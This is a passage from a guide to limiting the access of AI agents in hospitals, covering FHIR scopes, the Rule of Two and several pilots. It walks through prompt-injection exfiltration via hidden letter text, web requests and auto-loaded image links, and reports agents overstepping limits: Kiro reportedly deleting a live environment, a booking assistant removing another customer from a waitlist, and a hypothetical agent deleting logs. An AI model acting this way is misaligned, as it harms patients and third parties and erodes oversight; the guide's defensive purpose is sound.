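patient/Observation.rs?category=vital-signs
```

(The last two lines are slightly shortened. In full, they also name the coding system that defines each category.)

The first line asks the record system to select one patient for the session. The prefix `patient/` in the other lines confines the token to that patient. The letter `r` lets the agent read an item and `s` lets it search for items. The letters for creating, updating and deleting (`c`, `u` and `d`) are missing, so the agent cannot change the record. The agent also has no scope for clinical notes, which FHIR usually stores as `DocumentReference`, and no `offline_access`, which would let it renew its access after the clinician has logged off. The agent needs a new token for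 each patient.

If two patients called Maria Garcia were mixed up, the narrow scopes would stop the record system from returning the second woman's data. The broader scope `user/*.rs` covers every type of data on every patient the clinician may see, so the same mix-up could put one woman's allergies in the other's prescription. A developer might well choose it for a first version anyway, because it is easier to request and nothing fails for lack of a permission.

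Even the narrow scopes expose more data than the task needs. `Condition` includes psychiatric diagnoses as well as kidney disease, and the laboratory category includes HIV tests. The scopes also don't limit the agent to results from the past year. Some record systems don't support filters by category and offer only a single permission for all observations. The hospital can add a tool that returns just the latest potassium and kidney results with their dates. The tool keeps the other data from the model, but someone who steals the token can still read everything its scopes allow.

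### The clinician's rights or the agent's own

An agent working for a signed-in clinician can use part of that clinician's access. The record system then blocks the agent from any chart the clinician isn't allowed to open, and the hospital doesn't have to maintain a second set of access rules.

Hospitals often give clinicians wide access to records because nobody can predict who will arrive in the emergency department, and they rely on audits to discourage snooping. That works fairly well for people because they read slowly and can lose their jobs for snooping. An agent with the same rights could go through a thousand charts before anyone checked the log. It needs tighter limits than the clinician has, such as one patient per access token and a cap on the number of charts it can read per hour.

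An agent that works overnight has no clinician whose access it can use, so it needs its own identity. SMART on FHIR provides `system/` scopes for this, which can cover every patient the hospital's policy permits. To keep such broad access from the agent, the hospital can have a separate service hold the credential, read the ward's patient list, and give the agent a token for one patient at a time. On a ward with 24 beds, the agent would receive at most 24 short-lived tokens a night, and someone who stole one would get only one patient's chart. The service becomes an attractive target, but it runs ordinary code and never reads patients' notes, so it isn't vulnerable to prompt injection.

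Under either arrangement, the log should record the agent and the person it was working for. If an agent opens charts under a doctor's name alone, an investigator can't tell whether the doctor or the software looked up a celebrity's test results.

### How a read-only agent can do harm

A read-only agent cannot alter a record, but it may be able to send one elsewhere. For example, a referral letter in a patient's file could contain a line, hidden in white text, telling the agent to look up a drug guideline at a web address with the patient's name and diagnoses added to the end. If the agent has a tool for opening web pages and follows the instruction, its request delivers the data to whoever runs the site. Data can leak even without that tool, because some chat windows load images automatically. If the agent's answer contains an image link with the diagnoses in its address, they can leak as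 soon as the answer appears on the doctor's screen.

Such a leak requires outside text, private data and a way to send data out, a combination that Parkinson and colleagues forbid in a single session. Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", published in October 2025, likewise allows an agent at most two of the three in one session. It groups access to sensitive systems with access to private data, and the ability to change things with the ability to send data out. Meta says that an agent that needs all three should not work alone and requires, at a minimum, supervision such as human approval.

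The prescription agent has to see private data, so its designers can remove only one of the other two. Removing outside communication is usually easier. The agent gets no web access and no messaging tool, and the clinician's screen shows its answer as plain text, without links or images.

Removing outside text is harder than it looks because a medical record has many authors. Patients write portal messages and fill in questionnaires, other hospitals send letters, and staff scan in documents that patients bring. The scopes above leave out notes and letters, which helps a lot, but a medication request can also contain free text, such as a pharmacy's comment. The hospital's software would have to remove those fields before passing the request to the model.

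The patient's message asking for the prescription is also outside text. The clinic can process it in a separate session without access to the chart, where a model reads "please send more of my blood pressure pills" and picks "blood pressure" from a fixed list. Ordinary software then finds the matching drug in the record and starts a second session, which has access to the chart but not the message. At worst, a malicious message could make the model pick the wrong item. Because the second session also misses anything useful the patient wrote, such as that the pills make her dizzy, a person still has to read the message.

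Studies of medical uses suggest that hospitals shouldn't rely on the model to resist prompt injection. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee et al., 2025) reports that injected instructions succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated conversations with patients. Some of these instructions led models to recommend drugs that are dangerous in pregnancy. Most of the trials used small models that are now old, but a handful of attempts on leading 2025 models mostly succeeded too. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann et al., 2025) reports that all four models tested were susceptible to instructions hidden in medical images, which could make a model overlook a tumour.

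These attacks caused harm without sending any data out. An agent that reads an outside letter and a private chart but cannot communicate externally satisfies the Rule of Two, yet the letter might still cause it to leave an allergy out of its summary. A doctor who relies on the summary then unknowingly completes the attack. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege, not a replacement. Showing the source of each claim can help the doctor catch false statements but not omissions, because nothing on the screen points to what is missing. It would be safer to have ordinary software copy the lists of allergies and current medicines directly from the record and display them beside the agent's text.

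### Discharge summaries at Stanford

Stanford researchers built MedAgentBrief, an agent that drafts the part of a discharge summary that covers the hospital stay. They piloted it with 11 physicians on a 24-bed unit at Sequoia Hospital from 1 August to 11 October 2025. Each night the agent read the admission note and the daily progress notes. The physicians received the drafts by secure email each morning and could use, edit or ignore them.

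The agent produced 1,274 drafts for 384 discharges, and physicians used its text in 219 of the final summaries (57%). Stanford's *AI eases burden of hospital discharge summaries* reports that, in the 100 summaries that received feedback, physicians found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented content in two. They rated 88 as having no potential for harm if left unedited, and one as likely to cause moderate harm. That summary described a patient's switch from intravenous to oral antibiotics but didn't mention that the nine-day course was complete and that the tablets were a preventive measure for an unrelated condition. Independent reviewers judged that the summary posed no risk.

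The true error rate may be higher. Physicians gave feedback on 40% of the summaries they used but only 7% of those they didn't, and they may have left some unused because the summaries were poor. The benefits are also uncertain. Physicians estimated that the tool saved more than ten minutes per summary, while the record system's logs showed three minutes at best. Their average burnout score fell from 1.75 to 1.20 on a scale from 0 to 4, but the pilot had no comparison group.

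MedAgentBrief comes close to the narrow design described above, since it reads only a few types of note and emails its drafts to the patient's own physician. Because email can carry patient data out of the hospital, ordinary software, not the model, should choose the address. The tool stayed in routine use for six months after the pilot. Stanford switched it off in April 2026 because the supplier of its record system was about to introduce a similar tool, so the hospital now has to judge limits that the supplier designed.

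### Searching the chart at Duke

Scout reads much more of the record, including notes, imaging and pathology reports, laboratory results, medicines, allergies and vaccinations. It also reads documents that users upload. In the trial, 20 staff from seven specialties each worked through ten real charts, five with Scout and five without. The typical time per case fell from 9.67 to 6.03 minutes, including the time spent checking. Senior physicians scored the answers from 0 to 10 without knowing which had involved Scout. Accuracy and relevance were about the same with and without Scout, and completeness was 0.84 points higher with it.

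The trial had some of the advantages of shadow running, because the charts were real but the answers went only to evaluators and weren't used in anyone's care. However, the physicians who scored the answers had also chosen the charts and written the tasks, and there was only one physician per specialty.

Gao and colleagues also checked every claim in the answers for five patients. Of 187 claims, six lacked support in the sources that Scout cited, but two of those were true anyway. The other four were wrong, which is about 2% of all claims but nearly one per answer, because each answer contained about 37 claims. The mistakes were things like relying on an old note when a newer one contradicted it, rather than inventions. A citation wouldn't expose that error, because the old note does support the claim, so a clinician also has to check the note's date.

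From late September to the end of 2025, 213 people used Scout in a wider pilot and sent it 6,641 queries. They rated only 277 of the answers, giving 62.5% of those a 4 or 5 out of 5. More than half of the queries asked for broad summaries or chart reviews. It is hard to limit read access for these requests because nobody can say in advance which parts of a chart a summary will need. To save time, Scout also loads a patient's data as soon as a user asks about that patient. So its main limits are on which patients a user opens and where the data can go afterwards. The model's host is not allowed to retain the data, and Duke logs all interactions.

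Scout already has two of the three properties in the Rule of Two, because it reads outside text, such as an uploaded PDF from another clinic, in the same session as the patient's chart. A later feature that let Scout send its summaries to other people would add the third.

### ChatGPT and Epic

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that health organisations could connect ChatGPT to Epic, a widely used record system. Clinicians can ask what has changed since a patient's last visit or which recent results to review. OpenAI's *Using the Epic plugin with ChatGPT and Codex* describes the connection as currently read-only, so it can't update records, place orders or message patients. Each clinician signs in with their own Epic account, and the plugin can't open any chart that the account doesn't have access to.

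The set-up follows several of the practices in this section. Administrators first connect a non-production copy of Epic and test it with synthetic records. They then request a separate production connection, which has its own identifier and address. The instructions recommend giving the two plugins different names, such as "Epic Staging" and "Epic Production", to help people choose the right one. Separate sign-ins enforce the separation between the two systems.

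Access does not appear to be limited to one patient at a time. The sample prompts identify the patient by name or record number, which suggests that a clinician can ask about anyone they are allowed to see. An instruction planted in one patient's chart could then make the agent retrieve another patient's. A hospital should check whether its configuration can restrict a session to one patient, and test this with two synthetic patients before connecting real records.

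The evidence of safety comes from OpenAI itself. Its announcement, *Healthcare organizations can now connect EHR and additional industry data to ChatGPT* (2026), reports that physicians reviewed answers in 27 clinical uses and that 99.1% of their 4,363 ratings were "safe". It doesn't explain how serious the problems were in the other 39 or so. It also includes no measured results from a hospital, and the University of California, San Francisco, a pilot partner, was still exploring the tool with its frontline teams.

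The connection to Epic is read-only, but other tools that a clinician can use in the same conversation may not be. OpenAI offers plugins for Slack, Google Drive, SharePoint and Salesforce in the same workspace. If one of them can post a message or save a file, a session that combines it with Epic has both private data and a way to send that data out, and a scanned letter in the chart could contain malicious instructions. An administrator who reviews each plugin's permissions separately would miss this risk. The simplest precaution is a separate workspace for chart review that contains the Epic plugin and nothing that can write, send or open arbitrary web pages. Clinicians will find this inconvenient when they want to turn a summary into a letter, and some will copy the text into another window, but a person will at least have chosen what to copy and where to put it.

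## Letting an agent change live records and systems

An agent that can only read may mislead a clinician, but the clinician still decides what goes into the record. Once the agent can write, its mistake can reach a pharmacy before anyone sees it. A hospital can limit this risk by extending write access gradually and preparing to withdraw it quickly.

### From drafts to independent changes

At first, the agent only writes drafts. It has no permission to change the record, so a clinician who agrees with a draft enters the order. Later, the agent may make a change once a person has approved it. Eventually, it may make changes without prior approval within fixed limits, while people check a sample of them afterwards.

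| Step | What must be true first | What sends the agent back down |
|---|---|---|
| Draft only | In shadow running, the agent flagged most of the requests that clinicians refused | It repeatedly leaves out facts that matter, such as an allergy |
| Write after approval | Reviewers catch most errors planted in invented patients' drafts, and staff can cancel or correct every kind of change the agent makes | Reviewers start to miss planted errors, or the agent makes a change nobody approved |
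| Write alone within bounds | Thousands of approved changes contained no serious error, software enforces every bound, and staff have practised stopping the agent | A serious error, a breach of any bound, or a new model, new instructions or new tools |

A named person should approve any increase in an agent's permissions, but reducing them shouldn't have to wait for a meeting. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. They also want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval.

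Each approval should cover one exact change. The clinician should see the order as the pharmacy will receive it, because the agent's summary might describe a different dose. The credential service then issues a token that can write only that order, so any later change needs a new approval.

Showing that an agent can work alone takes many approved changes. By the same reasoning as for shadow running, 250 renewals without a serious error are consistent with a true error rate as high as about 1.2%, and 3,000 with a rate as high as about 0.1%. An agent with a 0.1% error rate that renews 70 prescriptions a day would still make a serious error about once every 14 working days, so the clinic also needs to know how often its clinicians make such errors.

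### Bounds for the repeat-prescription agent

A clinic with 2,000 repeat-prescription requests a month receives about 100 each working day. Its policy for an agent that writes alone might look like this:

```
task:    renew an existing prescription

allow create_renewal if
    drug is on the clinic's list
    drug, dose and directions = last prescription a clinician signed
    supply is 90 days or less
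    a clinician reviewed the medicine in the past 12 months
    required blood tests are in date and in range
    renewals created today < 30

hold each order for 4 working hours before sending it
otherwise pass the request to a clinician
```

The scope for creating prescriptions, `patient/MedicationRequest.c`, does not distinguish between drugs or doses, so the policy check has to enforce these bounds. It's safer still if the agent answers only "renew" or "hand over", and ordinary software copies the drug, dose and directions from the earlier prescription. An instruction hidden in the chart could then cause a renewal only if the request also stayed within every other bound.

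The list should contain drugs that are simple to monitor. Lisinopril could qualify, but warfarin, a blood thinner, should stay off the list because its dose depends on frequent blood tests.

The policy compares each request with the last prescription that a clinician signed, even if the agent has renewed it since. Otherwise each renewal by the agent would justify the next, and a patient could go years without anyone reconsidering the drug.

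The agent may hand any request over to a person, even one within every bound, but it can never override a bound. It should hand over a request if two records conflict, or if the patient has almost run out of tablets and can't wait four hours. Each handover needs a deadline, because a request that nobody opens for a week could leave the patient without medicine.

In the read-only design, a person still read the patient's message. An agent that changes records on its own removes that check, so the clinic has to replace it. The clinic could ask every patient a few fixed questions about side effects, new medicines and pregnancy, then send any "yes" and any free text to a clinician.

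### How many patients one error could reach

Suppose the laboratory changes its code for the potassium test. The agent's tool no longer finds any potassium results, and a programming mistake makes it treat a missing result as in range. The agent would normally renew 70 of the 100 daily requests, including 21 for drugs that require a potassium check. With a limit of 30 renewals a day and the same mix of drugs, the error affects 9 patients a day instead of 21.

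| Working days before someone notices | Patients affected with no maximum | Patients affected with a maximum of 30 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 9 |
| 5 | 105 | 45 |
| 20 | 420 | 180 |

Most of these patients would have normal potassium, but the clinic would have to recall all of them for a test. The maximum also sends clinicians 40 requests a day that the agent could otherwise have handled, which take two hours at three minutes each.

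A daily maximum gives much more protection against a fault that creates false requests. If an update made the agent treat all 6,000 patients on repeat medicines as having asked for more, the maximum would limit it to 30 orders in one night instead of up to 6,000.

As evidence of safety accumulates, the clinic could raise the maximum to 90, a little above the busiest normal day. This would no longer reduce the potassium error, but it would still stop the runaway update. Reaching the maximum would also become a useful alarm, because it would not happen on normal days, whereas a maximum of 30 is reached every day.

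Early detection limits both kinds of fault. Suppose a clinician checks 10 of the 70 renewals each day and would spot a missing potassium result 80% of the time. The fault affects 30% of renewals, so each check has a 24% chance of finding it, and the clinician has about a 94% chance (1 − 0.76^10) of finding it on the first day. If a fault affected only 1% of renewals, the clinician would take 13 working days on average to find it, but it would affect only about nine patients in that time.

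The four-hour hold lets staff cancel roughly the last half day's orders once they notice a fault. It should count only working hours, because a hold that expires overnight gives nobody a chance to act. (Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions has the same weakness at weekends.)

### What restoring a database cannot undo

In medicine, changed data may affect a patient before anyone restores it, even though engineers often call a change reversible if they can restore the data.

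| Action | Last chance to stop it | What a restored record leaves behind |
|---|---|---|
| Renewing a medicine | Before the patient takes it | The effects of the tablets |
| Ordering an infusion | Before the pump starts | The drug in the patient's blood |
| Ordering a CT scan | Before the scan | The radiation dose |
| Cancelling an appointment | Before another patient takes the slot | A delay in care |
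| Sending a test result | Before the recipient reads it | What the recipient now knows |
| Revealing which treatment a trial participant receives | Before staff see it | Staff who may judge that participant's symptoms differently |

Restoring a database can also do harm. If an agent writes 30 wrong orders at 9 a.m. and staff restore the 8 a.m. copy at noon, they lose four hours of everyone's work, perhaps including a newly recorded allergy or the evidence that a patient received a drug. Staff should usually cancel the wrong orders one by one, recording a reason for each, and restore the full database only if it has been destroyed.

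The agent can mark an order as cancelled or add a corrected version, but it should have no permission to delete or overwrite anything. If a job requires deletion, the system should hide the item first and erase it days later. Backups should require a credential that the agent can never obtain.

A second person should approve any action that can't be undone. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends classifying agent actions by their impact, likelihood and reversibility, which can help a hospital decide which actions need a second approver. The second approver should decide before seeing the first approver's answer, or the second approval may add little. In an emergency, the delay could harm the patient, so an agent should probably only draft emergency orders.

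Logs need protection too, because staff use them to find which patients an error has affected. In their guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an invented scenario in which someone asks an update agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent does both because its permissions allow it. They recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete them.

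### Stopping the agent

Any clinician or pharmacist who suspects a fault should be able to stop the agent without asking permission. Stopping it by mistake creates a few hours of extra work, while a delay in stopping a faulty agent might affect dozens of patients. It should be restarted only if its owner and a senior clinician agree.

The stop control prevents the credential service from issuing new tokens. Existing tokens work until they expire, so the agent could keep acting for up to two minutes with a two-minute token, or up to an hour with an hour-long one. Revoking access also doesn't cancel orders the agent has already queued. The same control therefore has to freeze the queue, or the system could keep sending faulty prescriptions for hours after the agent has stopped.

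An incident plan for the clinic could have six steps:

1. Stop the agent and freeze its queue.
2. Copy the logs to a place where nobody can alter them.
3. List every patient the fault could have reached.
4. Contact the patients in most danger first, and ask pharmacies to cancel orders that patients haven't collected.
5. Pass waiting and new requests to clinicians.
6. Find the cause, then restart the agent at a lower step.

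The clinic should rehearse this with invented patients and time each part. A rehearsal might show that only one engineer can produce the list, or that the pharmacy doesn't see electronic cancellations until the next morning. It also tests whether clinicians can take back 70 requests a day, which would take three and a half hours at three minutes each. If the clinic has assigned those hours to other work, it will be reluctant to stop the agent.

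### How carefully people approve requests

An approval protects patients only if the approver reads the request. Users of one coding agent approved 93% of its permission prompts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that experienced users let Claude Code run without individual approvals in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. It also found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often. Similarly, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts in electronic prescribing systems.

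Many drug alerts are irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them isn't always careless. But people find it hard to stay attentive when they rarely have a reason to refuse, and showing them fewer requests can help. In October 2025 Anthropic reported that sandboxing Claude Code had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, since the agent no longer had to ask before acting inside the sandbox.

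Suppose a coding agent makes 100 requests for permission a day, two of which should be refused. If sandboxing removes the need to ask about 84 harmless actions, the user sees only 16 requests, and one in eight should be refused instead of one in 50. Reviewing them is much easier, provided that the sandbox contains the other 84 actions.

Sandboxing can't do this for the prescription agent, because an order has to leave the sandbox to be useful, but the fixed bounds have a similar effect. Without the daily maximum, software and the agent handle 70 routine requests, and clinicians concentrate on the 30 that need judgement. However, a wrong order among the 70 goes to a pharmacy, whereas a mistake inside a sandbox can usually stay there.

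### Two agents with legitimate access

Neither of the following cases required an agent to steal a password or escape from a test environment.

In December 2025 Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, had a 13-hour interruption to Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, linked the interruption to Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms* summarises the reported account, in which Kiro decided on its own to "delete and re-create the environment".

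Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem, that the incident affected only one service in one of its 39 regions, and that no customer had asked about it.

The dispute is mainly about blame. By Amazon's account, a role had the wrong permissions, which is a failure of least privilege whether or not the agent also made a bad decision. Docker, which sells sandboxes for agents, writes that Kiro had the same operator-level access as the engineer and that Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. A person with that role could also have deleted the environment, as Amazon says, but most engineers would hesitate before deleting a live service, and access rules written for people often depend on that hesitation.

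PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* reports that an AWS spokesperson also said Kiro asks for authorisation before any action by default. If the Financial Times is right about the deletion, someone either approved it or had changed the default. A role without permission to delete the environment would have prevented this in either case.

The other case, from August 2026, was much smaller. A person asked an AI assistant to book gym classes in Australia. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the assistant changed the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not reverse this.

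The assistant did what its user wanted at the expense of another customer, who had no part in the conversation. Asking the user for approval might not have helped, because a prompt like "book Thursday's class?" would have left out the other customer. The booking system should have blocked one customer's assistant from altering another customer's place. Hospitals face the same problem, with higher stakes, when a patient's agent looks for an earlier appointment. A hospital's system should let an agent request a free slot but never change anyone else's position in the queue.

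### Epic's agents at two health systems

Some hospitals already run agents inside their record systems. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes agents built with Agent Factory, a tool from Epic that requires no programming. At Advocate Health, one agent summarises a patient's history and medicines for pharmacists verifying orders. ECU Health in North Carolina uses one agent to summarise records for nurses who arrange transfers and another to prepare for discharge meetings.

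These agents mostly produce text for staff, which is close to drafting. Advocate has gone further with agents that automate parts of infusion scheduling and send patients messages through MyChart, Epic's patient portal. HLTH doesn't specify whether a person approves each message or appointment. Whether someone does matters more than the quality of the summaries, because a wrong instruction about preparing for an infusion could cause a patient to lose the session.

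ECU reports that its transfer agent saves about 20 hours of chart review a week and has produced no hallucinations. HLTH does not give the number of summaries or explain how they were checked. Having no hallucinations in a large number of summaries would be surprising given Scout's error rate at Duke, though ECU may not count misreadings as hallucinations.

ECU also changed the discharge agent's instructions soon after launch because users found its summaries too long, and satisfaction improved. That change is sensible for an agent that only summarises, but an agent that writes orders should be retested even when it is just told to give shorter answers. A shorter answer might leave out the reason to refuse a renewal.

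### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing whether an AI system can eventually renew prescriptions alone. The state can temporarily waive rules for companies that test AI under supervision. In October 2025 it signed a 12-month agreement, extendable once by up to 12 months, with the telehealth company Doctronic. The signed text, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), limits the system to renewals of 30, 60 or 90 days for drugs on a fixed list. The system may not start or change a treatment, or handle controlled substances.

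A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. Doctronic then checks Surescripts, a prescription data network, and passes the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Otherwise the AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. Pharmacists can see that an AI produced the renewal and can refer it to a doctor. The limits resemble the clinic's in many ways, but the agreement sets no daily maximum and no delay before the order goes out.

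Doctronic's system sees much less than a clinic's agent would. It asks patients whether they have had the necessary blood tests, so it may know that a test took place but not the result. The drug list includes lisinopril and spironolactone, both of which can raise potassium, so limiting what the agent reads may make what it writes less safe. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examines whether to make the pilot conditional on access to patients' health records, and compares this with the information clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription.

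Under the agreement, a doctor reviews the first 250 patients' renewals before they reach the pharmacy and the next 1,000 patients' renewals afterwards. Doctors then check 5–10% of renewals each month. Press accounts differ. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes prior review of the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that doctors will sample 10% of cases in the second phase. The state can amend the plan in writing, so the terms may have changed.

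Whether doctors review 250 patients or 250 prescriptions per class affects how thoroughly each drug is checked. Doctronic's list has 191 drugs, so 250 patients with one renewal each would average 1.3 reviewed cases per drug. The system could finish the first phase without a doctor having checked how it handles some of the drugs.

The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, but not the values those measures must reach. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) adds that the system must demonstrate consistent safety before it moves to the next phase. Officials can also change or cancel the pilot at any time. That is a strong power, but a fixed threshold would be harder to dispute once many patients relied on the service.

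In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The officials refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. The pilot remained in that first phase seven months after it began.

Results from the first five months are encouraging but limited. The table applies the percentages from Fierce Healthcare's report to 1,000 requests.

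| What happened | Requests |
|---|---|
| The AI recommended renewal | 720 |
| The first doctor agreed | about 655 |
| The first doctor wanted more information, but the second found renewal appropriate | about 43 |
| Neither doctor found renewal appropriate on the information gathered | about 22 |
| The AI passed the case to a doctor, who agreed with its caution | about 193 |
| The AI passed the case to a doctor, who thought it overcautious | about 87 |

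If the AI had been writing alone, about 22 of every 1,000 requests would have produced a renewal that neither doctor found appropriate without more information, though not all of these would necessarily have harmed the patient. Doctronic's own doctors made these judgements, and a second doctor apparently looked only at renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the reported agreement from 91% to 97% but could not lower it. A fairer check would also send some of the first doctor's approvals to a second doctor who didn't know they had been approved.

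Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more of the cases where it was overcautious. That would help patients, but the tuned system might also approve some of the 193 cases that the original was right not to approve. The earlier results wouldn't show whether this had happened, so the company would need to repeat at least part of the first phase.

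About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy updated its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page to report no serious safety incidents and no robust evidence of benefit yet. Outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to manipulate the system. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely, but that judgment does not cover what a determined user could obtain.

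The American College of Physicians objects that agreement rates alone cannot show that the tool is safe to act independently, and that a renewal request may be a chance to notice a worsening condition. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) similarly notes that doctors use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for preventive care. The agreement limits how many renewals a patient can have without seeing a clinician, which answers part of this objection.

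Responsibility for errors is less clear. Becker's Hospital Review reports that Doctronic has malpractice insurance covering the AI, while Stanford Law School notes that the company's terms of service disclaim liability. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue, but the state promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal the AI authorised, if the doctor had no contact with the patient. A doctor's name on the prescription therefore doesn't mean a doctor has checked it or will answer to the licensing authority for it.

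Stanford Law School had also criticised the lack of any plan for independent evaluation. Fierce Healthcare reports that the state has since begun an independent review. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the state announced outside evaluators and new pilots, including acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion, Nolla and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health have signed on. Health systems hold the test results that Doctronic has to ask patients about. If they share those results, an agent could check potassium before renewing lisinopril, but it would also need access to far more of each patient's record.
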